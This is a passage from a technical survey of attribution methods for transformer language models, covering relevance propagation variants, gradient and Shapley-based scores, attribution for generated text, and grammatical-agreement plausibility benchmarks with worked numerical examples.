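Chefer and colleagues faced another problem at the residual connections, where large values from the two branches can nearly cancel. If the branches contribute 1001 and −1000, which add up to 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1001 and −1000. The total is right, but such numbers can grow out of control over many layers. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance of the two branches, which in this case gives each about 0.5. This keeps the scores bounded but hides that one branch opposed the other.

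*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows where conservation fails for gradient times input, a score that multiplies each input by the output's gradient with respect to it. In attention heads, the total relevance can change if the softmax inputs are correlated with the vectors that the head averages. The failure is worse in layer normalization, where only about a millionth of the relevance gets through if the variance is 1 and the small constant in the divisor is the usual $10^{-6}$. Doubling a vector hardly changes its normalized version, so the gradient with respect to the vector's size is almost zero.

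The solution treats the attention weights and the divisor as constants. In practice, this takes a few changes to the model's code to block gradients through those quantities. Gradient times input on the altered model then gives the LRP scores, with no more computation than an ordinary gradient requires.

To test the scores, Ali and colleagues replaced every token with an "unknown" token and restored the originals in order of relevance. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, with a maximum of 1. On short film reviews, plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855, fixing only the normalization divisor gave 0.907, and fixing both gave 0.908, so nearly all the improvement came from normalization.

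Signed scores can also be used to look for bias. Ali and colleagues attributed the difference between a sentiment classifier's positive and negative outputs to the input tokens, then collected the scores of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction furthest towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the names that pushed it furthest towards negative.

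### Giving relevance to the attention weights

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption of fixed attention weights. When a layer multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each. It passes the weight's half back through softmax to the query-key products, then splits it equally between the query and the key. In the earlier example, "who" could now receive relevance for directing attention to the name.

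For softmax, let $e_j$ be the input for token $j$, $\alpha_j$ the resulting weight and $R(\alpha_j)$ the relevance of that weight. The rule is

$$R(e_j) = e_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j\sum_m R(\alpha_m)\Big)$$

Suppose two tokens have softmax inputs of 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the relevance of these weights is 3 and 1. The first token gets a relevance of 2 × (3 − 0.88 × 4), or about −1.05. It has 88 percent of the attention but only 75 percent of the relevance, so attending to it more would lower the output. The second token gets zero because its softmax input is zero.

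The total has changed from 4 to −1.05, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance across the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, since softmax produces positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. Distributing the difference among the tokens instead can make their scores extremely large. In one passage about Mount Everest, two earlier rules that did this produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

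AttnLRP keeps Ali and colleagues' normalization rule, which treats the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify the rule formally by deriving it from a linear approximation around zero.

| | DecompX | LRP as in Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Input to output | Output to input | Output to input |
| Attention weights | Fixed | Fixed | Receive relevance |
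| Normalization divisor | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Biases | Shared among the tokens | Absorb relevance | Absorb relevance |
| Cost | $N$ vectors per position, for all outputs | One forward and one backward pass per output | One forward and one backward pass per output |

AttnLRP did better than the fixed-weight version in Achtibat and colleagues' tests. In one test, they removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area is better. On film reviews in LLaMa 2-7b, the area was 2.50 for AttnLRP and 1.72 for fixed weights. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, the top-scored token was in the correct answer 96 percent of the time for AttnLRP and 50 percent for fixed weights. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94 and 91 percent. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Mixtral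 to its additional softmax functions and multiplications, which select specialised subnetworks and control what the feed-forward layers pass on.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model Phi-1.5 completes with "Arctic", it identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Switching off this neuron and strongly amplifying one associated with sweets made the model say that ice bears live in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can affect the answer, though strong amplification may change many other predictions too.

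*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a weakness of the equal split with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The scores differ even though the two networks compute the same function. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in either network. These three effects add up to 72, so no scores that add up to 24 can match them all. When inputs interact, a method's scores cannot both add up exactly to the output and predict the effect of removing each input.

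You et al. then compared the two versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores in BERT, on two sets of film reviews. Fixing the attention weights gave the better match, especially in the middle and later layers. They accept that AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens step by step. The results don't contradict each other, because those tests change many tokens together, while leave-one-out changes only one.

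The choice also depends on the model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb in sentences from a set of 29,000. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

| Model | LRP with fixed attention weights | AttnLRP |
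|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 89% |

ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI, did best on GPT-2 small, with 87 percent, but reached only 69 percent on Llama-3.2-1B. It splits the logit among the model's blocks but doesn't trace the feed-forward networks' contributions back to tokens. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking changes. Llama's feed-forward network multiplies two functions of its input, unlike GPT-2's, which could favour AttnLRP. But AttnLRP also did better on BERT, whose feed-forward network doesn't do this.

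### Propagation in large decoders

Backward methods are practical for large decoders because the compute they need doesn't grow with the number of scores. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025), which studies models including Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, uses AttnLRP to estimate how deep in the network a token's representation still contributes to the answer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to use with new architectures by applying it to the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

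Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry a vector backwards instead of relevance. The output layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and its dot product with the final representation gives that token's logit. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) takes this vector for the chosen token and works out an equivalent "effective target" $t_i^{(0)}$ for each position at the input. The score of token $i$ is then a dot product:

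$$S_i = x_i^{(0)} \cdot t_i^{(0)}$$

At each attention head, the vector goes back through the value, query and key, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In the feed-forward network, one linear function of the input supplies content, and another, passed through an activation function, gates it. LTP gives each of these two paths a weight of 0.5 and replaces the gate's activation function with the same kind of line that DecompX uses. LTP takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP.

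With these default weights, LTP's rules are essentially the same as AttnLRP's, because AttnLRP's equal splits produce the same proportions. Jantsch and colleagues don't include AttnLRP in their main comparison, so the good results below support this general approach more than they show that LTP improves on it.

The test replaced the vectors of the top-scored tokens with zeros, then did the same to all the other tokens, and subtracted the area under the first probability curve from the area under the second. Higher scores are better. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP scored 28.1 on factual statements, compared with 19.6 for the next best method, and 30.2 on film reviews, compared with 11.9. Its lead was small on questions about a paragraph, where the answer usually depends on one short phrase: LTP scored 74.8 and simple averages of attention weights scored 72.4.

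The difference in speed was much larger. On the questions, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452. DePass carries separate parts forward, as DecompX does. The two methods used similar amounts of memory because Jantsch and colleagues ran DePass in batches. On the short factual statements, LTP was only about three times faster.

LTP's scores don't add up exactly to the logit. On 200 factual statements, the normalized gap between their sum and the logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input (0 would mean no gap). Jantsch and colleagues attribute the gap to the softmax rule and accept it in return for stable scores.

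LTP was also tested against activation patching, which replaces a component's output and measures how the answer changes. Across 1,024 attention heads, the LTP and patching scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. LTP was therefore a good guide to the effect of intervening on the few heads with large effects, although its scores aren't additive.

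LTP's adjustable weights also make it possible to test DecompX's assumption, because putting all the weight on the value and content paths amounts to treating attention and gates as fixed. On factual statements, scores were best with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on those paths for input tokens, and about 20 percent for heads and neurons. Fixing the attention weights therefore makes scores somewhat less accurate for input tokens, at least on this task, and considerably less accurate for the model's internal components.

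## Scores from gradients and from removing input tokens

Unlike DecompX and relevance propagation, gradients and token removal do not need a rule for every kind of operation in the network, because they treat the whole model as a function $F$ that maps the input vectors to one number, such as the difference between the logits of "do" and "does". They also capture a token's influence on where the model attends, which DecompX leaves out.

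### Turning a gradient into one number per token

The gradient of $F$ with respect to a token's input vector $x_i$ is itself a vector. Each entry measures how fast $F$ changes as the matching entry of $x_i$ increases. There are two common ways to reduce it to a single score:

$$\text{gradient norm: } \Big\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big\|_2 \qquad\quad \text{gradient times input: } x_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

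The gradient's norm measures how sensitive the output $F$ is to small changes in the token's vector. It can't be negative, so it can't indicate that a token counted against the prediction. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score can be positive or negative. It estimates how much $F$ would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the vector shrinks.

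That assumption can be badly wrong. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input reaches 10 and then outputs the amount above 10. At an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input is 10.01. At an input just below 10, gradient times input is zero.

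Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follows the gradient along the way instead. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, and it averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

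The dot product again gives one signed number per token. The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points sufficient but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with $F(x)-F(x')$ and adding points if the two don't match.

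They also used the method to find a flaw in a model that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The scores mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the model also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

DeepLift (Shrikumar and colleagues) also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It runs the model on both inputs and records how much each unit's value differs between them. At an activation function, it divides the difference in output by the difference in input and uses this slope in place of the gradient. It multiplies the slopes backwards through the network, then multiplies the result by $x_i - x_i'$ and sums over the token's entries. These scores also add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. If a unit's input and output are both zero at the baseline, DeepLift uses the same slope as the straight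 line in DecompX. The original rules cover linear layers and functions of a single input, so applying DeepLift to attention requires further choices.

DeepLift saves computation, but its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues built two such networks. For one input, DeepLift gives the two features scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Relevance propagation has the same weakness, as the scores for 2 × 3 × 4 showed. This matters most for explaining the model's behaviour, since the two networks behave identically.

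### Removing one token, or every combination of tokens

Occlusion replaces one token with something neutral and measures how far the output falls. It gives one number per token directly, without using gradients, but a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra passes. Value Zeroing applies the same idea inside a single layer by zeroing a token's value vector instead of removing the token itself.

Shapley values extend removal to every combination of tokens. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

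$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. This is the average over joining orders described for attention flow, with the tokens as players and the output as the payoff. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ join before token $i$. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ outputs, or more than a million for 20 tokens. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, researchers sample random orders or fit a linear model to the outputs for a sample of combinations.

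### One function, two sets of answers

A very small function is enough to make these methods disagree:

$$F(a,b) = \min(1,\ a+b), \qquad a=b=1, \qquad \text{baseline } a=b=0$$

Gradients and removing tokens one at a time can both fail when either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output, as when a film review contains two words of praise and either one would make a classifier certain. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a small network.

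| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0 | A small change in either input leaves the output at 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | The gradient is zero |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | The other input keeps the output at 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second |
| DeepLift | 0.5 | 0.5 | The sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the slope is 0.5 |
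| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Whichever input comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing |

The scores of zero correctly reflect that changing one input while keeping the other fixed does not change the output. They don't mean that neither input matters, because removing both lowers the output to 0. The scores of 0.5 divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output between the two inputs, so they don't imply that the output would fall by 0.5 if only $a$ were removed.

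Sarpong and Commey use the function $F(a,b)=ab$ at the same point. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give 0.5 to each input. Removing either input reduces the output to zero, so removal gives each a score of 1. Removal can therefore distinguish two redundant words from two words that only work together, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical scores in both cases. This makes removal scores more useful for finding out whether a prediction depends on a single word, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values more useful for giving redundant words some credit.

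The choice of baseline can change the scores as much as the choice of method. The table shows the scores for $\min(1,a+b)$ on the same input with three baselines.

| Baseline $(a,b)$ | Difference to divide | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the output is already 1 before $b$ changes, so there is no increase to divide between the inputs. With the baseline (0, 0.5), Integrated Gradients gives $a$ twice as much credit as $b$ because $a$ changes twice as much along the path. Shapley values give them equal credit because changing either input alone raises the output to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a larger difference for the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated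 Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero vectors. No word has a zero vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. The best baseline also depends on the question. For example, "picture" is a better baseline than zero for testing whether a model used the fact that "pictures" is plural, because it changes the grammatical number but keeps the noun.

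Another way to remove a token is to average the model's output over many possible replacements. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing replacements without regard to the other inputs and drawing those that are likely given the other inputs. The two methods give the same result only if the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

### Gradients between representations

$F$ doesn't have to be the model's final output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* introduced hidden token attribution, which takes the gradient of a representation inside BERT with respect to each input vector. If $x_i^\ell$ is the representation of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the share of input token $j$ is

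$$c_{ij}^\ell = \frac{\|\partial x_i^\ell/\partial x_j^0\|_2}{\sum_k \|\partial x_i^\ell/\partial x_k^0\|_2}$$

This gives a whole-model score up to layer $\ell$ without multiplying layer scores together. In BERT-base, on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens, a token's influence on its own representation fell steadily with depth:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
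|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If every token contributed equally, each would account for about 1.7 percent, so even 10.7 percent is roughly six times an equal share. The closest neighbours contributed most of the context in every layer, although distant words gained influence in the later layers.

Mixing appears far greater in these figures than in the context-mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues, who attributed less than a fifth of BERT's new representations at each layer to other tokens. Some of the difference probably arises because hidden token attribution adds up the norms of the other tokens' gradients, so dozens of small influences in different directions make a large total. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before taking the norm, which lets them cancel. A gradient also measures sensitivity, which can be high even where the actual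 contribution is small.

A token's identity is much easier to recover than its share of the gradient would suggest. After the last layer, the linear transformation that matches vectors to their original words still identified the right token 93 percent of the time. The only candidates were tokens from the same example, so a fairly weak trace of the original could be enough. The form of that trace also changes with depth. A transformation trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in layers 11 and 12, while one trained on the last layer worked well on earlier layers.

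In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used gradients to measure how input tokens influence the output of individual attention heads. The tokens that influenced a head's output often differed from the positions it attended to, which they attribute to mixing in the layers below, but some patterns persisted through all the layers. They conclude that attention weights can still describe what a head does locally.

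### Attribution for generated text

A classifier makes one prediction, so one set of scores can explain it. A model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions, and each token it writes becomes an input for the next ones. With a 100-token prompt, scoring every input token for every prediction produces nearly 40,000 scores. Some methods try to improve the scores for each prediction, and others combine them into an explanation of the whole answer.

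#### Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives

Blanking out a word can leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. *ReAGent: A Model-agnostic Feature Attribution Method for Generative Language Models* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) introduces a method that avoids this by filling the gap with words that a second model, RoBERTa, predicts would fit. ReAGent replaces some of the tokens, measures how much the probability of the next output token changes, updates the importance scores, and repeats these steps with other selections of tokens. It needs the output probabilities of the model being explained but not its weights.

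Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the replacements from the model itself and use all of them. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(r\mid p_{i\to w})\;P(w\mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ at position $i$. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to obtain the probability of $w$ given the words on both sides, which a language model doesn't directly output. They calculate it from how probable $w$ is after the preceding words and how probable the rest of the prompt is after $w$.

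Suppose only two words could fill a position, and the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual word and 0.1 with the other. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual word 20 percent likely, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the rest of the prompt makes it 80 percent likely, the denominator is 0.5 and the score is only 0.18. In both cases, swapping the words would lower the response's probability from 0.6 to 0.1. The score therefore measures what a word adds to the information in the rest of the prompt, and a predictable word gets a low score even if the response depends on it.

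A negative score means that the model would have assigned its response a higher probability with other words in that position. Such scores can suggest a more specific correction to the prompt than most other methods do. In one example, a small Llama model gave a confused reply to a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favored a token that would turn the word into something like "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues wrote "Sentence" instead, the model answered coherently.

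#### Combining gradients with attention

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) introduced in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, works from inside the model. In each selected layer it takes the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. The score of input position $i$ is

$$H_i = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i\, w\cdot v_i\big)$$

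where $v_i$ is the position's value vector. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would estimate how much the logit would fall if the layer lost that value vector, which is the same removal that Value Zeroing performs. Huang and Chan instead rescale the query-key products so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, because softmax weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens.

In the toy layer, suppose the logit rises one for one with the first coordinate, so $w = (1,0)$. With the attention weights, "pictures" would score 0.8, the full stop 0.14 and [MASK] zero. The rescaled weights of 0.36, 1 and 0 give scores of 1.42, 0.2 and 0. The order stays the same in this example, but the position with the lowest query-key product always scores zero, however much its value vector contributes. Grad-ELLM then combines each position's scores across layers, which brings back the problem that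 a position in an upper layer also holds information from other words.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

$$\mathrm{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a version of attention rollout that ends at the target and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $I_i$ measures how much the next-token distribution changes when the method masks token $i$. $S_i$ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part.

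Pramanik and colleagues added second derivatives because a gradient can be zero even though a larger change in the input would affect the output. But $\min(1,a+b)$ is flat around $a=b=1$, so its second derivatives are zero there too. Masking one input also leaves the output at 1, so HETA's formula would still give both inputs a score of zero. $S_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's vector to itself, which is zero for the function $ab$, where the whole interaction lies in the part that relates $a$ to $b$. HETA would detect this interaction through masking, much as occlusion does.

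HETA was tested on 2,000 texts, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. It put more weight on the relevant words in the science passage than nine other methods did, and ReAGent came second. Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, chose the relevant words, so the test measures plausibility. The size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret. The paper defines the measure as one part of a total of 1 minus another part, so it can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores range from 4.25 to 5.10.

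#### Tracing an answer through earlier output

All four methods can score one output token at a time. Longer answers are often explained by adding up the prompt's scores for the output tokens of interest and ignoring the scores of earlier output. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this misses much of the explanation when a model works step by step. Their method, CAGE, takes the scores from any existing method, sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each output token to sum to one. It then follows every route from the answer back to the prompt, including routes through earlier output.

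Suppose a prompt has two sentences, "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 2 pens". The model first writes "Ann starts with 12 pens" and then "She has 10 left". The scores below are invented:

| Output sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2 pens" | "starts with 12 pens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann starts with 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "She has 10 left" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we ignore earlier output, the sentence about boxes gets only a quarter of the credit for the final answer. CAGE passes on the 0.6 that belongs to the intermediate step, so this sentence gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the sentence about giving pens away gets 0.36. For longer texts, let $A$ be the full matrix of scores, with zeros in the rows for the prompt. The total influence is

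$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

This is close to attention rollout, with steps of the answer in place of layers, and it has some of the same weaknesses. It assumes that an intermediate sentence passes on influence in the same proportions as it received it, and it can't represent evidence against an answer. Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing the two constraints on the scores made the results much worse.

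CAGE was tested with five underlying methods on maths problems, questions about long passages and lists of facts. One test on the maths problems deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE improved the scores for all 40 combinations of method, model and measure, by an average of 16 percent. In 17 of 20 cases in another test on the same problems, CAGE spread its scores more evenly over the sentences needed for the solution. If the model writes only one sentence, CAGE has no earlier output to trace and gives the same result as the underlying method.

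### Costs and independent comparisons

The five methods differ enormously in cost:

| Method | Main computation | Models in its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Repeated runs of the model, plus a second model to suggest replacements | Six decoders of various sizes |
| Probabilistic attribution | One run for every prompt position and every token in the vocabulary | Eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
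| Grad-ELLM | One backward pass per output token | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B |
| HETA | One masked run and several products with the Hessian for every input token, for each output token | GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 |
| CAGE | The underlying method for every output token or sentence, plus one matrix calculation | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so probabilistic attribution takes about 1.5 million runs for a 30-token prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements but have not yet tested this.

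Each paper reports favourable results for its own method. Zhao and Shan, for example, found ReAGent consistently more faithful than seven other methods. Later papers that compare a new method with ReAGent and Integrated Gradients provide a partial check on such results, because the researchers care more about their new method winning than about how the older ones rank against each other.

ReAGent did poorly in Huang and Chan's comparison, which blanks out tokens according to their scores while keeping the expected amount of remaining text equal across methods. The comparison has two tests, and higher is better in both. When the test kept the highly scored tokens, ReAGent had the lowest average of all the methods except random scores on both Llama and Mistral. When the test removed them, ReAGent averaged 0.761 on one model and 0.502 on the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores.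 Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps because it is slow, which may partly explain its poor results. They also ran Integrated Gradients with 16 points, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

The same results give only weak support for Grad-ELLM. It had the best average on both models when the test removed highly scored tokens, but on one model it led DeepLift by only 0.003. On the other model, its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where test scores are several times larger than on the other datasets. Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLift all had better averages over the remaining four datasets. No method was clearly best when the test kept the highly scored tokens instead.

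Walker and Ewetz's results also cast doubt on the value of ReAGent's careful replacements. On the maths problems without CAGE, ReAGent's area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.277 in Llama 3 8B and 0.202 in Qwen 3 8B. Replacing each sentence with end-of-text tokens gave 0.285 and 0.195. A variant that made the same replacement but measured the change in the whole output distribution did better than both, with 0.238 and 0.161. Integrated Gradients had 0.429 and 0.204. But the test also deletes sentences by replacing them with end-of-text tokens, which favours methods that compute their scores the same way.

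Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with ReAGent, occlusion and three other methods on six models and found it better or nearly as good in most cases. They used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank the methods.

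## Plausibility tests with grammatical cue words

English grammar determines which word ought to matter when a model chooses between "do" and "does". In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", only "pictures" determines the form of the verb. Researchers call "pictures" the cue word and the wrong answer, "does", the foil. How much "pictures" actually contributed to a model's choice is unknown, but a score that gives it little weight conflicts with the grammar of the sentence. Researchers don't have to mark the important words by hand, because the grammar identifies them.

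*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used grammatical agreement to test attribution scores, alongside a hand-annotated benchmark. Later tests mostly take their sentences from *BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019). They wrote templates for 67 types of grammatical contrast and generated 1,000 pairs of sentences for each, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Twenty native speakers judged five pairs of each type. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and their individual judgements did so 88.6 percent of the time.

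Grammatical agreement is useful for testing attribution methods because language models are good at it. GPT-2 preferred the correct sentence in 89.0 percent of pairs testing subject-verb agreement and 93.3 percent of pairs testing determiner-noun agreement. The corresponding figures for individual people were 90.9 and 92.2 percent.

BLiMP doesn't mark the cue words, but simple rules can find them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used a parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, to find the subject of a verb or the determiner of a noun. It used a second program to find the words that a pronoun refers to.

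### Five datasets and three encoders

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses five BLiMP datasets on which models are highly accurate:

| What must agree | Example | Correct word | Foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Many teenagers were helping [MASK]. | themselves | herself |
| Determiner and noun | Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums. | these | this |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective between them | Sara noticed [MASK] white hospitals. | these | this |
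| Verb and subject, with another noun between them | The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne. | do | does |
| Verb and subject | Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair. | has | have |

Mohebbi and colleagues had 4,276 sentences in total. They used half for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) and half for all the tests. They examined three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning trained each model only to choose between the correct word and the foil, which encourages it to concentrate on the cue. BERT's accuracy was 0.96 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after.

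For each layer and method, they took every token's score for the target [MASK], made the scores positive and scaled them to sum to one. They then compared these scores with the cue's position in two ways.

The first measure is the total score of the cue tokens, $\sum_i S_i\xi_i$, where $S_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\xi_i$ is 1 for cue tokens and 0 for all others.

The second measure, average precision, uses only the ranking. If the $m$ cue tokens have ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_m$, then

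$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

With a single cue token, average precision is one divided by the token's rank. If a cue consists of two tokens that rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

In the toy layer, where "pictures" is the cue, the measures give these results:

| Method | Total score on "pictures" | Rank of "pictures" | Average precision | Total score if [MASK] is left out |
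|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Norms | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Norms with residual | 0.26 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

### Results by layer

Value Zeroing put more weight on the cue word than the other context-mixing scores did in every layer of BERT, and it also ranked the cue higher. It also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, before and after fine-tuning. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores in BERT, probably because so much of the weight goes to separators and punctuation. Norm-based scores did considerably better than raw attention.

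When the residual connection and normalization were added to the norms, the cue almost disappeared from the scores. The layer scores of GlobEnc and ALTI, without rollout, also did poorly. Taken at face value, these results would mean that BERT hardly uses the cue. Mohebbi and colleagues attribute the success of Value Zeroing to its coverage of the whole layer, including the feed-forward network.

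The gradient-based scores (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift) highlighted the cue only in the early layers. This is what one would expect if the model has already used the cue by the later layers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the scores failed. Mohebbi and colleagues computed the gradient of the model's output with respect to the representations at each layer, so these scores measure how much the answer still depends on each position from that layer onwards. The output layer reads only the final representation of [MASK], so once the information that "pictures" is plural has reached [MASK], changing the vector at "pictures" should have little effect on the answer.

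The choice of output to explain may also have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Mohebbi and colleagues explained the score of the correct word alone, which depends on much more than the word's grammatical number. Yin and Neubig compared this approach with explaining the difference between the scores of the correct word and the foil, using GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar decoder. Explaining the difference generally matched the cues better, especially when the cues were far from the predicted word. Attributions for the correct word alone did not always match the cues better than random attributions did.

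### What the two measures reward

The toy layer suggests a different reason why the methods that include the residual do poorly. Adding the residual to the norms shifts weight to [MASK], which can never be the cue, so the total score on "pictures" falls from 0.77 to 0.26. If [MASK] is left out of the comparison, "pictures" gets 0.85 with or without the residual.

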